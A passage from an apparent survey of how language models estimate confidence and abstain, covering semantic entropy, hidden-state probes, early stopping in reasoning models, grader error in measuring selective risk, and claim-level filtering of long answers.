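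The simplest score based on this idea is the share of samples that give the most common answer. It works well for maths problems, where a program can compare the final numbers. However, extra samples don't always add much. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) tried several scores for separating the maths problems that Qwen3-4B could solve from those it could not. On macro F1, which counts both groups equally, agreement among five answers scored 0.78, while the lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76 with a fifth of the computation. Using the lowest probability rather than the average keeps filler words from masking one doubtful token.

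Sampling also depends on the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. If it is too low, all the samples are the same, and if it is too high, the model makes errors that it would not normally make. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at an intermediate value of 0.5. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports a case in which a very small model chose option D with a token entropy of zero, meaning no measurable doubt, while five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. The paper presents this as doubt that sampling reveals and token probabilities miss. But a token with a probability of almost one should come up almost every time. The samples probably came from a more random setting than the original answer, so the paper is partly comparing two settings, not just two measures of doubt.

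### Semantic entropy

When answers are sentences, a program first has to recognise which ones mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues built this into a score called semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues later refined. It takes three steps:

1. **Sample.** The model answers the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples.
2. **Group by meaning.** A second model reads two answers together with the question and decides whether the first implies the second, and then whether the second implies the first. If both hold, the answers go into the same group. It is enough to compare a new answer with one member of each existing group.
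3. **Calculate the entropy.** The probabilities of the answers in each group are added up and rescaled so that the groups' probabilities p_c sum to one. The score is SE = −Σ p_c ln p_c.

A low entropy means high confidence. For the four texts about Australia, the entropy over exact wordings is

−(0.40 ln 0.40 + 0.27 ln 0.27 + 0.23 ln 0.23 + 0.10 ln 0.10) = 1.29.

Grouping the three texts that name Canberra leaves two meanings, with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, and lowers the entropy from 1.29 to 0.33. If the four texts had named four different cities, the entropy would have stayed at 1.29. The entropy over wordings is 1.29 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them.

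A discrete version uses the share of samples in each group, so it needs no token probabilities. If seven of ten samples say Canberra, two say Sydney and one says Melbourne, the entropy is 0.80. It is zero when all ten agree and 2.30 when all ten differ. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version performed about as well as the full one.

The 2023 version also used a different practical formula, which averages −ln p over the groups with equal weight. For Canberra and Sydney the result is 1.20 instead of 0.33, because the unlikely answer counts as much as the likely one. Kuhn and colleagues describe this as an unbiased estimate of the entropy, but that would require weighting each group by its probability, as the 2024 formula does.

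In an early test, Kuhn and colleagues ran OPT, an open language model with 30 billion parameters, on TriviaQA. Ten sampled answers to a question had an average of 1.9 different meanings when the model's answer was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 83%. Simply counting the meanings reached 79%, so most of the benefit on these short answers came from grouping the samples by meaning. The difference was larger on CoQA, where semantic entropy reached 77% and counting reached 66%.

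Farquhar and colleagues made a broader comparison, with 30 combinations of models and question sets and answers one sentence long. They asked reading-comprehension questions without the passages, to make them harder. The average AUROC was:

| Confidence score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 79.0% |
| P(True), with examples in the prompt | 69.8% |
| Entropy over exact wordings, length-normalised | 69.1% |
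| Classifier trained on hidden states | 68.7% |

The models in this comparison date from 2023, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap may be smaller for larger models.

Most of the computation in semantic entropy goes into sampling the answers. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) puts this at five to ten times the computation of a single answer. Comparing the meanings takes relatively little computation, because a much smaller model can do it and there are usually few groups.

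The grouping step can fail. When Farquhar and colleagues asked for the launch date of a British television service, some samples said "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The second model grouped these as different meanings, so the entropy was high even though all the samples agreed on the year. Such mistakes make the system abstain unnecessarily. If the second model instead put different answers in one group, the system would be too confident.

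Semantic entropy fails more seriously when the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. The entropy is then zero, just as it would be if every sample gave the correct answer, and drawing more samples doesn't help. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is not meant for errors a model has learned from its training data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 58% for semantic entropy with five samples on TruthfulQA, where many errors are of this kind. Classifiers trained on the model's hidden states reached 77% to 92%.

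### Scores learned from labelled answers

If a model's wrong answers are as consistent as its right ones, telling them apart requires information from outside its own output, such as labelled examples. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a second language model, called a reward model, to judge solutions to school maths problems. Some versions learned from people's judgements of each step, others from whether the final answer was correct. The main model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The system used the reward model's scores to choose one, and abstained if the chosen solution had a low score.

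With the version that learned from individual steps, 14.1% of final answers were wrong at full coverage. Abstaining on 30% of the problems reduced this to 2.7%, and abstaining on half reduced it to 1.5%. These figures imply that about 41% of the answers in the first 30% withheld were wrong, compared with about 6% in the next 20%. Most of the benefit came from the first 30%, as one would expect from Chow's theory. The method needed a lot of computation because it used 96 solutions per problem.

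Kadavath and colleagues tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly before it had written anything. They gave the model an additional output, P(IK), for the probability that "I know" the answer. For each question, they sampled 30 answers and trained P(IK) to predict the fraction that were right. This fraction can overstate what the model knows when a question has many right answers. A model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 could pick at random and be right about three times in four, without knowing what "composite" means.

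P(IK) worked well on questions like those in its training data and unevenly on others. Kadavath and colleagues trained one version on trivia questions alone, and another that also learned from arithmetic, code and LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Neither version saw the maths word problems of GSM8K during training:

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia alone | AUROC, trained on four tasks |
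|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 86% | 87% |
| Arithmetic | 93% | 99% |
| Writing Python functions | 69% | 88% |
| LAMBADA | 61% | 85% |
| GSM8K | 62% | 75% |

The version trained on trivia was also badly calibrated on the new tasks and mostly gave probabilities that were too low.

Training P(IK) changed the whole language model. A probe takes less computation to train and leaves the model unchanged. As the model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. The probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples which hidden states go with right answers. It adds almost no computation to each answer, but outsiders can't use it on a model whose provider shows them only the text.

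Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, tested probes of hidden states on six language models. They scored each method by the usefulness of its decisions to trust or reject an answer, averaged over tasks with different penalties for error. Perfect decisions would score 1. For choosing the right software tool and filling in its inputs, the best probe scored 0.88 and the raw probability of the text scored 0.53. Recalibrating the raw probability on labelled data raised its score to 0.78, achieving more than two thirds of the probe's gain without using hidden states. For one-sentence summaries of scientific papers, recalibration alone scored 0.77 and the best probe 0.78.

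### Confident errors at strict targets

A confidence score can have a high AUROC and still be unreliable among the answers it ranks as most confident. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues studied this problem in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), testing four small open models on trivia and medical questions. Many of Qwen3-4B's answers to TriviaQA had a semantic entropy of almost exactly zero, including some wrong ones.

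If half of all answers have zero entropy and 20% of those are wrong, even the strictest threshold that releases any answers must release all the zero-entropy ones. The selective risk therefore starts at 20%, and the system can't meet a target of 5%. Phillips and colleagues call this a risk floor. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, none of the entropy-based scores brought the error rate below 15% at any useful coverage.

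They then trained a probe to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. On TriviaQA, neither score was best for every model:

| Model | AUROC of semantic entropy | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.4% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 84.4% | 88.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 82.3% | 75.0% |

The two scores were only moderately correlated, so each contained information that the other lacked. The probe could separate answers with the same zero entropy, for example. Phillips and colleagues combined the two with a logistic regression, which generally improved the ranking and lowered the risk floor. Thresholds chosen for a strict target also came closer to it on new questions. (When a system answered nothing, they recorded the model's error rate at full coverage, which may make the entropy scores look worse at strict targets than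 they were.)

The combination did not reliably improve on semantic entropy for the hardest medical questions, where the models were often wrong and the probe was harder to calibrate. It also still requires sampling multiple answers. One can avoid this by replacing semantic entropy with the average token probability, or with a second probe that learns to predict semantic entropy from the hidden state. Phillips and colleagues tested only short answers and models with up to eight billion parameters.

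### Confidence during reasoning

Reasoning models change what the probability of an answer means, because that probability now depends on the working written before the answer. Once a model has written a derivation that ends in 204, it is likely to give "204" a high probability, whether or not the derivation is sound.

Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, tested whether this probability is still useful and how it changes when a model reasons for longer. They gave two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Every answer is a three-digit number, which avoids the problems of wording and length. They varied the amount of reasoning from 500 to 8,000 tokens. If a model tried to finish early, they added "Wait" to make it continue, and they made it answer when it reached the limit.

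More reasoning made the models more accurate when they answered every problem, and it raised the average confidence of DeepSeek-R1's right answers. But with a high confidence threshold, accuracy on the answered problems sometimes fell as the models reasoned for longer. This isn't necessarily a bad sign, because selective accuracy can fall while a model gives more right answers. Suppose a model with little time answers three problems and gets all three right, and with more time answers fifteen and gets thirteen right. Its selective accuracy has fallen from 100% to 87%, but it has given ten more right answers.

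Jurayj and colleagues also scored the models as in *Jeopardy!*, subtracting as much for a wrong answer as they added for a right one. Both models scored much higher with a threshold of 0.95 than when they answered everything. The two were about equally accurate when they answered every problem, but DeepSeek-R1 did clearly better with the threshold and a large reasoning budget. The test had only 30 problems, so one answer changes the accuracy by at least three percentage points, and small differences mean little.

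Much of the reasoning may also be unnecessary. *Settle* (2026) interrupted a model's reasoning at many points and recorded its current answer to see how early the answer settled. In 88% of its attempts at 500 maths problems, Qwen3-4B reached the right answer early and kept it. In half of these cases, it did so within the first 21% of the text. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, stopping each attempt once it reached the right answer would have raised accuracy from 86% to 94%. Most of this gain came from attempts that ran out of tokens, since the model reached 94% without early stopping when the limit was 16,000. The calculation also requires knowing the right answer, so it gives an upper limit for practical methods.

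Practical early-stopping methods check a signal while the model reasons, such as confidence or agreement between successive answers, and make the model answer once the signal is strong enough. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) surveys these methods, which are meant to save computation on problems the model has already solved. A selective system also needs a rule for giving up on problems it is unlikely to solve.

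Models don't reliably abstain on their own, even when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes models that note in their reasoning that information is missing but still produce an unsupported answer. The paper proposes making the model assess whether the question is answerable before trying to solve it, and stop at once if it is not.

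*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of Chow's rule at every token for questions that have an answer. Let V be the probability that the final answer will be right, given the question and the text so far. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention r, the model should stop and abstain as soon as V falls below r. In Chow's terms, r is 1 − d.

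If V is known exactly, this rule is never worse on average than always finishing, because it only replaces attempts worth less than r with something worth r. But it can stop an attempt too soon. Suppose r is 0.4, V is 0.3, and the next step will show whether an idea works. There is a one-third chance that it does, which raises V to 0.9; otherwise V falls to zero. Stopping now is worth 0.4, while taking one more step and then deciding is worth ⅓ × 0.9 + ⅔ × 0.4 ≈ 0.57. Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule is at least as good as a single check at a fixed point if solutions that fall below the threshold never recover before that point. They also prove that the rule is optimal when the language model is optimal, but this has little practical use because such a model would answer every question correctly and have no reason to abstain.

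To estimate V, they trained a probe on the model's hidden states. Each position in a finished solution served as a training example, labelled by whether the final answer turned out to be right. They compared this method with others that make a single decision, either before the solution begins or after a fixed number of tokens. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, these were the accuracies when the system abstained on 90% of the problems:

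| Model | Accuracy without abstention | Best single check | Check at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 75% | 91% |

Perfect ranking would have given 100% in both cases. On the easier problems of GSM8K, both models' accuracy rose from 87% or 88% to 92% when they abstained on a tenth of the problems. The single checks came after at most 100 tokens, so the comparison doesn't show whether the rule is more accurate than scoring the finished solution, though scoring at that point would save no computation.

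Deciding before the first token saves the most computation. When the rule abstained on 10% of the problems, it saved 63% to 86% of the tokens that deciding this early would save, and at 90% abstention it saved 92% to 95% of them. The probe also worked on problems unlike its training problems. After training on GSM8K alone, it did almost as well on OlympiadBench as a probe trained on OlympiadBench itself.

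## Judging whether a free-form answer is correct, 2023–2026

Measuring selective risk requires judging whether each released answer is correct. A program can judge an image classifier's answer by comparing two labels, but a grader has to decide whether a free-form answer states the right fact, and graders make mistakes.

### Exact match, overlap scores, people and models

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared exact match, which accepts only answers identical to a reference answer, with human judgement on 141 short answers from two language models. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepted any answer containing the reference, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones.

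Overlap scores give partial credit for shared words. ROUGE-L, which many studies of confidence scores have used, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference. Precision is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the answer, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference. The F1 version is the harmonic mean of the two, and an answer passes if its F1 exceeds a threshold such as 0.3. If the reference is "Canberra", the correct answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a precision of 1/6, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.29, so it fails. If the reference is that whole sentence, the wrong answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney" passes with an F1 of 0.83.

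A language model can also grade an answer by reading it alongside the question and the reference and deciding whether it agrees with the reference. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE-L and a model grader with the consensus of three people on 200 answers. Agreement with the consensus, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.72 for the model grader and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. The published figures imply that people judged 130 of the answers correct, and that ROUGE-L marked 100 of these wrong and the model grader 24. The sample exaggerates the difference because it was chosen to include many answers on which the two graders disagreed.

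In other tests, model graders agreed with people on 92.8% of 3,313 items from list-type answers in *ListQA* (2026) and on 92.7% of 300 answers in *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents. The *AMA-Bench* counts imply that its grader rejected 7.3% of the correct answers and accepted 7.4% of the wrong ones. Agreement varies with the questions and the grader. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), kappa was as high as 0.93 on TriviaQA and as low as 0.71 on HotpotQA.

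Human graders don't always agree either. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), three people graded answers to trivia questions and agreed with the majority 98.5% of the time on average. Each person's own vote counted towards the majority, which raises this figure. In a later, harder test by Feng and colleagues, annotators had to look up the facts themselves instead of comparing answers with a reference. Two annotators disagreed on 44 of 400 answers.

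### How a risk of 2% becomes 5.7%

Suppose a system releases 1,000 answers and 20 of them are wrong, so the true selective risk is 2%. If a grader fails 4% of correct answers and passes 10% of wrong ones, it fails 39 of the 980 correct answers and 18 of the 20 wrong ones. The measured risk is then 5.7%, and more than two thirds of the answers counted as errors are actually correct.

If r is the true risk, a the share of correct answers that the grader fails and b the share of wrong answers that it passes, then

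measured risk = a(1 − r) + (1 − b)r.

The same grader does much less damage when the true risk is higher:

| True selective risk | Measured selective risk | Share of failed answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 81% |
| 2% | 5.7% | 69% |
| 5% | 8.3% | 46% |
| 10% | 12.6% | 29% |
| 20% | 21.2% | 15% |
| 40% | 38.4% | 6% |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that imperfect graders generally understate high accuracy and overstate low accuracy. This is a problem for selective prediction because people use abstention to reach high accuracy. If a grader marks 4% of correct answers wrong and also accepts some wrong answers, halving the true risk from 2% to 1% lowers the measured risk by less than a point. Meeting a measured risk limit of 5% requires a true risk of about 1.2%, which reduces coverage. No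 threshold can meet a limit of 3%, since even a perfect set of answers would have a measured risk of 4%.

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), randomly flipping 10% of the labels used to set the threshold cut the share of questions that the system answered from 84.9% to 8.5%, although the risk stayed within its limit. *SCOPE* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that judge which of two answers is better. Both papers regard this as a safe way to fail, but it is safe only because most answers are right, so random flips create more apparent errors than they hide. If a grader instead passed half of the wrong answers and failed no correct ones, a true risk of 10% would be measured as 5%.

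If a and b are known, one can reverse the formula:

r = (measured risk − a) / (1 − a − b).

In the example, this gives (0.0572 − 0.04)/0.86 = 2%. Lee and colleagues estimate both error rates from a sample that people have also graded, and calculate a confidence interval for the result. When the risk is low, a small mistake in *a* changes the result substantially. Estimating *a* at 3% instead of 4% would give a risk of 3.1%, and estimating it at 5% would give 0.8%. By their variance formula, estimating the risk to within half a percentage point would take about 7,700 human-graded correct answers. Having people grade a random 3,000 of the system's answers would give the same precision without any model grader.

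A grader's error rates measured on one system's answers may also be wrong for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured 1 − a − b for a model grader on biology questions. It was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Fiedler found that using one model's error rates to correct both models' scores could make the more accurate model look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference. Similarly, error rates measured on all of a system's answers may not hold for the confident answers it releases.

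### Grader errors that favour one confidence score

Random grader errors make every confidence score look worse but leave their order unchanged. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive a formula for this case, which simplifies to

measured AUROC = ½ + (true AUROC − ½)(1 − u − v),

where u is the share of passed answers that are wrong and v the share of failed answers that are right. With the grader from the example, a true AUROC of 90% would measure 85% if 40% of the answers were wrong, but only 63% if 2% were.

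The order can change when the grader's errors are related to the confidence score. Santilli and colleagues examined answer length as a possible source of such a relation. They tested eight confidence scores with seven graders on four question sets, using one-sentence answers from four models of about seven billion parameters. Four people also rated each of 450 answers, and the two graders based on language models agreed with them best. For several of the other graders, agreement depended heavily on the threshold, and the best threshold varied between question sets.

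Switching graders changed the ranking of the confidence scores. With overlap scores as graders, counting the words or characters in an answer was competitive with much more elaborate methods, but with model graders it came last. The probability of a whole answer falls as the answer gets longer, and so does its ROUGE-L F1. A long correct answer therefore tends to get low confidence and be wrongly graded as incorrect, which the evaluation counts as a success for the confidence score.

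*The Illusion of Progress* gives figures for one case, the answers of Mistral 7B to questions from NQ-Open. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, and Eigenscore and eRank are based on the model's internal activations:

| Confidence score | AUROC with ROUGE-L as grader | AUROC with a model grader |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 92.5% | 67.8% |
| Eigenscore | 87.3% | 66.9% |
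| Perplexity | 85.2% | 58.4% |
| Semantic entropy | 83.6% | 72.9% |

Semantic entropy moved from fourth place to first. The paper gives the fall in perplexity's AUROC as 45.9%, but this is the difference divided by the lower figure. The fall is 31% of the original AUROC.

Answer length may still be a real sign of error. In another test with Mistral and a model grader, wrong answers tended to be longer, and the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 71%, close to the 73% of semantic entropy. Santilli and colleagues may have found a weaker effect because they limited answers to one sentence.

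Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, showed how a researcher could exploit the choice of grader. The lowest token probability ranked among the three best uncertainty scores in 12.5% of tests when they averaged over several model graders, and in 50% when they picked the grader that favored it most.

Feng and colleagues found that a bad grader can also lead a designer to build a system that abstains too much. They used exact match to grade answers when choosing between a model's stated confidence and recalibrated versions of it. They compared these by Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the verdict (1 for right, 0 for wrong). For one correct answer, the stated confidence was 1.00 and the recalibrated confidence was 0.72. The squared errors should have been 0 and 0.08, but exact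 match marked the answer wrong, which changed them to 1 and 0.52. Whenever a correct answer is marked wrong, the comparison favours the lower confidence.

Selecting by exact match favored versions with lower confidence, which did worse than the stated confidence when humans judged the answers. At a threshold of 0.8, these versions accepted 57 fewer correct answers per 100 and rejected only 8 more wrong ones. On a second set of questions, the disadvantage was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

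Santilli and colleagues recommend using a model grader and checking its verdicts against human judgments on the task at hand. They warn against using the same model to grade answers and supply the confidence score, because its errors could affect both. Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest averaging results across several graders and prompts, and found that four graders roughly halved the variation in measured performance. But averaging can't remove an error that all the graders share. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), three model graders from different companies agreed 91.8% of the time on average, but graders given the same incomplete reference can agree on a wrong verdict.

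### Questions with more than one reading

Sometimes the question itself prevents a clear verdict. "Where is the World Cup going to be?" could ask for a country or for the cities that will host the matches. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, distinguish doubt about what is being asked from doubt about the answer. They write the probability of an answer a to a question q as

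P(a | q) = Σ_d P(d | q) · P(a | d),

where each d is one possible reading. A model may be unsure of the reading, of the answer to a given reading, or of both.

To separate the two kinds of doubt, they used AmbigQA, in which annotators had marked more than half of a sample of search-engine questions as ambiguous and written out the possible readings. They first tested PaLM, a Google language model, on the clear questions alone, where only doubt about the answer should remain. They then tested it on clear and ambiguous questions together, using examples in the prompt to show the model how to state a reading before answering.

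They compared four confidence scores. Likelihood was the probability of the generated text. For the next two, the model produced ten samples: repetition was the share that matched its main answer, and diversity was one minus the number of different answers divided by ten. The last was self-verification, the P(True) method of Kadavath and colleagues. They also tested Flan-PaLM, a version trained to follow instructions. These are the levels of coverage at 80% accuracy:

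| Confidence score | PaLM, clear questions | PaLM, mixed | Flan-PaLM, clear questions | Flan-PaLM, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 44.2% | 17.4% | 70.7% | 27.3% |
| Diversity | 44.8% | 16.1% | 74.7% | 28.1% |
| Repetition | 45.4% | 26.2% | 71.2% | 52.9% |
| Perfect ranking | 64.6% | 56.0% | 82.3% | 72.0% |

On clear questions, the first three scores were about equally good, while self-verification allowed only 9.0% coverage with PaLM. Cole and colleagues did not try self-verification on the mixed set, where repetition was clearly the best score and almost doubled the coverage with Flan-PaLM. With PaLM, repetition had an AUROC of 82%, compared with 73% for likelihood. Five samples gave most of the benefit, with 24.3% coverage. Offering "Unknown" as a possible answer worked badly, as PaLM still answered 95% of the mixed questions and 46% of those answers were right.

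In these figures, an answer is right if it fits any of the listed readings. When a stricter rule required it to fit the reading closest to the one the model had stated, repetition's coverage with PaLM fell from 26.2% to 20.6%. On questions whose answers depend on the date, it fell from 13.5% to 2.4%, slightly below likelihood's 3.0%. Cole and colleagues say the stricter rule did not affect the order of the methods, which is true of AUROC but not of coverage on these date-dependent questions.

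The grading may also have favored repetition. Cole and colleagues used exact match both to compare the samples and to grade the answers. If an answer can be worded in many ways, its repetition score is low and exact match is more likely to mark it wrong, even if it is correct. Santilli and colleagues describe this kind of shared bias, although short answers leave less room for it.

### Asking what the question means

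Low repetition doesn't show whether a model is uncertain because the question is ambiguous or for some other reason. Cole and colleagues tried several ways to detect ambiguous questions, and the best was right 58% of the time on a set where 53% of the questions were ambiguous. The difference matters if the system can ask the user for clarification, which isn't an option when it can only answer or abstain.

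How much a clarifying question helps depends on why the model is unsure. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.3 for abstaining and 0.1 for asking a clarifying question. A user's question has two readings with different answers. The model gives the readings probabilities of 60% and 40%, and it is 95% sure of its answer to either. If it answers the likelier reading, it is right with probability 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, so the expected penalty is 0.43. If it asks first and the user says which reading they meant, the expected penalty is 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, half the penalty for abstaining.

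If the question is instead perfectly clear and the model is still 57% sure of its answer, asking what the user means would lose 0.1 and gain nothing, and the model should abstain. Its confidence is 0.57 in both cases, so a threshold on confidence alone cannot correctly determine when to ask and when to abstain.

Evaluations often give models no credit for asking for clarification. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (2024) searched answers for phrases that express uncertainty, and its list grouped "clarify your question" with "I don't know". Cole and colleagues say a practical system should be able to ask for clarification, but they measured only answering and abstaining.

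### Hedged answers

A user may find "probably Canberra, but check" more useful than either a flat answer or silence. A grader still has to put it in a category. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, with three grades:

- **Correct:** the answer fully contains the reference and does not contradict it.
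- **Incorrect:** the answer contradicts the reference, even with a hedge.
- **Not attempted:** the answer does not fully give the reference and does not contradict it.

The grading instructions in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) allow hedging if the answer contains the full reference answer and no errors. A model that hedges all its doubtful answers therefore gets the same grades as one that states the same answers as fact. One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play in a World Cup match, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. An answer that names him but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is graded incorrect.

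Graders differ on what counts as "not attempted". If a question asks for a full date and the answer gives only the year, SimpleQA's definition counts it as not attempted. *Cortex* (2026) instructs its grader to mark incomplete answers as incorrect. This choice affects both coverage and risk. Suppose a system gives 700 right answers, 50 wrong ones, 50 incomplete ones and 200 plain refusals. If the incomplete answers count as not attempted, coverage is 75% and selective risk is 6.7%. If they count as incorrect, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 12.5%.

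In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) looked for answers that SimpleQA's grader marks inconsistently. They graded each answer ten times with the grader's randomness set high, then read the answers whose grades varied most. Some were soft refusals, such as a reply that a television series never gives the exact number of years a character worked somewhere. Others were replies that the information was hard to find, with a request for more details. The grader was also inconsistent on correct answers with extra information and on numbers that were nearly right, such as 180 stars an hour instead of 200.

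### Better references and audited graders

Researchers can reduce these problems by improving the questions, the references and the graders. Wei and colleagues wrote SimpleQA's questions to have a single indisputable answer and had a second person answer each one independently. They still estimated that about 3% of the questions had problems, most often ambiguity, such as a distance that could be measured by road or by air. Haas and colleagues removed ambiguous questions and replaced exact numbers in the reference answers with acceptable ranges. On the same 1,073 questions, the new ranges alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score, which combines accuracy on all questions with selective accuracy, from 56.5% to 58.4%.

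Feng and colleagues built a grader that does not depend entirely on the references. It accepts an answer that matches a reference, and otherwise compares it with facts retrieved from Wikipedia. The search uses only the question, so a wrong answer can't influence the evidence. The grader then fills in a fixed form, which a program turns into a score between 0 and 1. They tested it on answers from an older dataset, where about 30% of the sampled answers marked wrong were in fact correct:

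| Grader | Average credit lost on correct answers | Average credit given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82.1% | 1.0% |
| Reference contained in answer | 28.4% | 5.8% |
| Model grader with references only | 19.8% | 2.7% |
| Model grader with retrieved facts | 8.2% | 7.3% |

The retrieved facts helped mainly with correct answers that were missing from the references. On answers that the dataset marked correct, the simpler model grader was more accurate. Better grading did not clearly lead to a better choice of confidence score. In a check on new answers, the improved grader and most of the others led to the same choice, which was very slightly worse than the score chosen using human verdicts.

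Even with the best grader in the table, a true risk of 2% would appear as almost 10%. The sample probably contained more difficult cases than usual, and graders make fewer errors on carefully written questions. For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions, then checked all 56 answers that the model grader had failed and found that 15 were correct. If the grader passed no wrong answers, it failed about 1.6% of the correct ones, and a true risk of 2% would appear as 3.5%.

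Some graders can decline to give a verdict. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) adds an "unknown" grade for when the grader is unsure, and averages three grades per answer. The grader in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) searches the web when it is uncertain, and flags the answer for human review if it is still uncertain afterward. In the experiments, however, nobody reviewed the flagged answers, and the evaluation left them out. Leaving out doubtful cases can distort the measured risk. Feng and colleagues found that when earlier model graders replied "cannot judge", 79% to 89% of the answers were correct.

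Wei and colleagues checked every failed answer by hand, which takes little work when error rates are low. In the example with 1,000 released answers, a person would read the 57 failed answers and regrade 39 as correct. The measured risk would fall from 5.7% to 1.8%, close to the true 2%. The two wrong answers that the grader passed would go undetected, and finding them would mean reading most of the 943 passed answers too.

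## Long answers that are partly right, 2023–2026

Suppose a language model writes a biography with 30 factual claims, three of them false. A system that can only release or withhold the whole text must either publish the three errors or withhold 27 true claims. Selecting which texts to release helps little, because almost every long text contains an error. If each claim has a 0.9 probability of being right, independently of the others, only 4% of such biographies contain no errors. Even at a probability of 0.99, about a quarter contain at least one.

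Researchers therefore began to select claims instead of whole answers. Their systems split an answer into claims, give each one a confidence score, and decide what to do with each claim separately.

### Splitting and checking

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a widely used way to measure the accuracy of long texts. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages, and scored them in three steps:

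1. A language model split each text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and a person corrected the list.
2. Another person compared each fact with Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant.
3. The score was the average share of supported facts, leaving out the prompts that the system declined to answer.

Scoring whole sentences would have been too coarse, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

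ChatGPT scored 58.3%, the older InstructGPT 42.5%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. The score is a selective accuracy at the level of claims, with no matching measure of coverage, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts and InstructGPT only 0.5%. Min and colleagues point out that a model can also raise its score by writing fewer facts.

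Splitting an answer into facts can distort its score. "She won awards, including two Oscars" becomes "she won awards" and "she won two Oscars", so one achievement earns credit twice. Every fact also has the same weight, so being American counts as much as winning the Oscars. *OpenFActScore* (2025), the open-source version, makes the same assumption.

A fact marked "not supported" isn't always false. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts. Two thirds contradicted Wikipedia or were missing from a page that should have included them. Five were matters of opinion, and three were annotation errors. In one of the errors, the fact that a man had worked for a newspaper was in Wikipedia's article about the newspaper but not in its article about him.

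An automated version, in which a language model does the splitting and checking, estimated the scores with an error of less than 2%. Wrong verdicts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so the low error doesn't show that the verdicts on individual facts are equally reliable.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, developed a method that deletes claims from an answer until the remaining text has a probability of being free of errors that the user chooses, such as 80%.

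A less specific answer is easier to get right. If Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, then "Kentucky" is also correct, and an empty answer can't be wrong. For a long text, raising the confidence threshold produces a similar series of less specific versions. Each version contains only claims from the one before it, and the last is empty.

Suppose a text has four claims, with confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and only the claim at 0.6 is false. The threshold must be above 0.6 to remove it, which also removes the true claim at 0.4. The method finds this minimum for a set of example texts and then picks one threshold for all future texts:

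1. The model answers n example prompts, and people mark every claim as true or false.
2. For each text, a program finds the lowest threshold above which no false claim remains.
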